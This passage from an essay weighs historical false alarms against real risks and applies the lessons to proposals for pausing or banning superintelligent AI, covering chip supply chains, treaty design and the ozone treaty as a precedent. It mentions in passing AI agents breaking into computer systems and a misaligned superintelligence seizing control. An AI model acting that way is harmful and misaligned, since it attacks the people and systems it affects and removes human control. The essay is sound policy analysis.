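The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Critics of regulation had also listed acid rain and ozone depletion as false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner judged both to be real risks. They concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

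Their result is striking because critics supplied the cases and had reason to pick strong examples. But four in 88 is not the share of all warnings that prove false, because in almost half of the cases the evidence was unsettled or no government had acted. Among only the real risks and the false alarms, four out of 32 were false, or about 13 percent. Counting every alarm that governments ignored as false would raise the share to 15 out of 43, or 35 percent. That would be too high, because the ignored alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

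Some of Hansen and Tickner's classifications are also debatable. For example, they class the flavoring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while American regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published their list so that others could check it.

### Why lists of cases mislead

Such lists are a poor guide to whether a new warning is right because their compilers choose cases after learning the outcome. Collections of late lessons start with dangers that proved real, and collections of false alarms start with dangers that came to nothing. Both tend to miss warnings that were wrong and quickly forgotten. To find out how often warnings are right, a researcher would have to list every serious warning made in, say, 1970 and check how each one turned out.

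A danger that people avert can also look like one that never existed. Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real, and people take a measure certain to stop it. No disaster will happen in either case, so its absence gives no reason to change the estimate. If the measure had only a 50 percent chance of working, the absence of a disaster should lower the estimated chance that the danger was real to one in three.

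When no disaster follows, people need other evidence to judge the danger. Scientists know that the ozone danger was real because they measured both the chlorine and the falling ozone. For swine flu, the rest of the world served as an unvaccinated comparison group. Y2K is harder to judge because so many countries shared the same repaired software. If a pause in AI development were followed by no catastrophe, people would have the same trouble deciding whether the pause had been necessary. They could not observe what the unbuilt systems would have done, and they would have no comparison group in which development had continued.

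### The argument from failed predictions

Skeptics often argue that earlier predictions of doom failed, so the one about AI will fail too. When someone cited old fears about coffee, Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that people have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He argued that an example of a failed fear would be useful only if false panics were more common than ignored dangers, which he thought nobody had shown and perhaps nobody could.

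He also thought it mattered how the skeptic had found the example. People have feared so many things that anyone who looks for an unfounded fear will find one, so finding one proves almost nothing. A fear picked at random would be slightly more informative, but we have much better evidence about whether particular things are dangerous.

Alexander admitted that people on his own side make the same mistake. Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked this as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible, but he realized that one mistaken denial is no stronger as evidence than one mistaken fear. The same criticism applies to citing asbestos as a reason to believe warnings about AI.

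A better version of the skeptics' argument draws on a whole class of predictions. The writer Maciej Cegłowski argued that people have long expected the world to change completely in the near future, and that fear of superintelligence looks like another example. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, answers that many people wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, without examining their aircraft, would have lost.

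MIRI's answer is right, but someone who can't judge the engineering can still reasonably start from the record of similar beliefs. That record doesn't justify an estimate of zero. If 19 out of 20 comparable warnings had been false, the starting estimate would be 5 percent, the same as the median answer in the surveys of AI researchers.

### Five conditions, and where AI stands

Five conditions could make it easier to act early: visible harm, an agreed way to measure the danger, a cheap substitute, a small number of producers and an enforceable rule. The table applies them to each case. The entries are judgments, and some conditions fit swine flu and the famine forecasts poorly because neither involved a product to restrict.

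| Case | Visible harm | Agreed measurement | Cheap substitute | Few producers | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Ozone loss, from 1985 | Yes | For many uses | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | None | No | Safer experiments | Few laboratories | Through funding |
| Y2K | Shown in tests | Yes, for each system | Repaired software | No | Mostly unnecessary |
| Swine flu | Twelve sick soldiers | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Vaccination was voluntary |
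| Famine forecasts | Some hunger | Disputed | Better seeds | Not applicable | None |
| Advanced AI | Lesser harms only | No | For some uses | Yes, for now | Not yet |

These conditions don't guarantee a quick response. Leaded petrol had few producers and a known alternative from the start, yet Americans used it for decades. A quick response also doesn't require all of the conditions. Preparing for Y2K required action by an enormous number of computer owners, but each had a reason to repair their own systems and gained nothing by waiting for others. Meeting the conditions also doesn't prove that a danger is real, since biologists paused experiments that were probably safe.

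AI does badly on the first two. People have seen AI agents break into computer systems, but a superintelligence seizing control would be a much greater harm, and there is no agreed way to measure its probability. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, notes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that before the first atomic test, physicists calculated that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. AI scientists, he says, have made no such reassuring calculation. He is right, but they have no calculation showing a large danger either.

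Existing AI could provide some, but not all, of what a superintelligence would offer. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a pause would be easier than many past restrictions because people would keep the products they already use and few companies could lobby against it. The first point is sound, but the second is hard to defend given the industry's record spending on lobbying in 2026.

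The small number of chip producers is the condition that most favors early action on AI. PauseAI points out that one company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, while TSMC manufactures most of those chips and Nvidia designs many of them. Aaron Scher of MIRI estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that about three factories produce the key components of nearly all AI chips. Inspectors could in principle track everything that leaves those factories. But this advantage would shrink if other countries built their own factories or if researchers found ways to train powerful models with fewer chips.

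### The ozone treaty as a model for a ban

Campaigners for limits on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol. PauseAI lists it first among successful agreements, and *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses it as evidence that countries can cooperate against a catastrophe. A caption in *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), published in TIME, describes the ozone hole as "an existential threat to humanity stopped when the world quickly came together". "Quickly" is fair for the two years after the hole was discovered, but the caption leaves out the eleven years before that.

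Scher uses the protocol more carefully, to show that a treaty on AI would have a precedent, and says plainly that this doesn't make one easy. One difference is the size of the industries. He puts the CFC market at around $10 billion at the time of the treaty and compares it with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion in 2025. That sets annual sales against the value of a company's shares, and he more cautiously estimates that the AI industry was about 30 times larger than the CFC market. Countries also expect much greater advantages from superintelligence than they did from CFCs.

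Another difference could make agreement on AI easier, because governments would have less to gain by cheating. A country that cheated on the ozone treaty could sell cheap CFCs while the damage was spread across the whole world. A government that accepted the warnings about misaligned superintelligence would expect it to kill its own people too.

The treaty Scher has drafted with colleagues would also have to forbid more than the Montreal Protocol did. It would ban large training runs, place AI chips in facilities that an international agency could monitor, and restrict research on better methods. He calls the research ban one of the plan's weak points because it is hard to verify. He also suggests limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips in a large training run must share results constantly, but answering users' questions requires much less communication between groups,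 so slow connections would hamper training while still allowing ordinary use. The limit could fail if developers learned to train models across poorly connected chips.

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, objects that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist," but legally, countries can. PauseAI notes that about 60 countries have fully or partly banned human cloning, although there is no verified case of a cloned person. The practical difficulty is knowing what to ban. Chemists could list the CFCs by formula, but nobody can say which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a safe limit would have to forbid some harmless systems too.

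Agreed measurements also helped countries enforce the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. Air samples can't reveal a secret AI training run, although a large data center uses enough electricity to be hard to hide.
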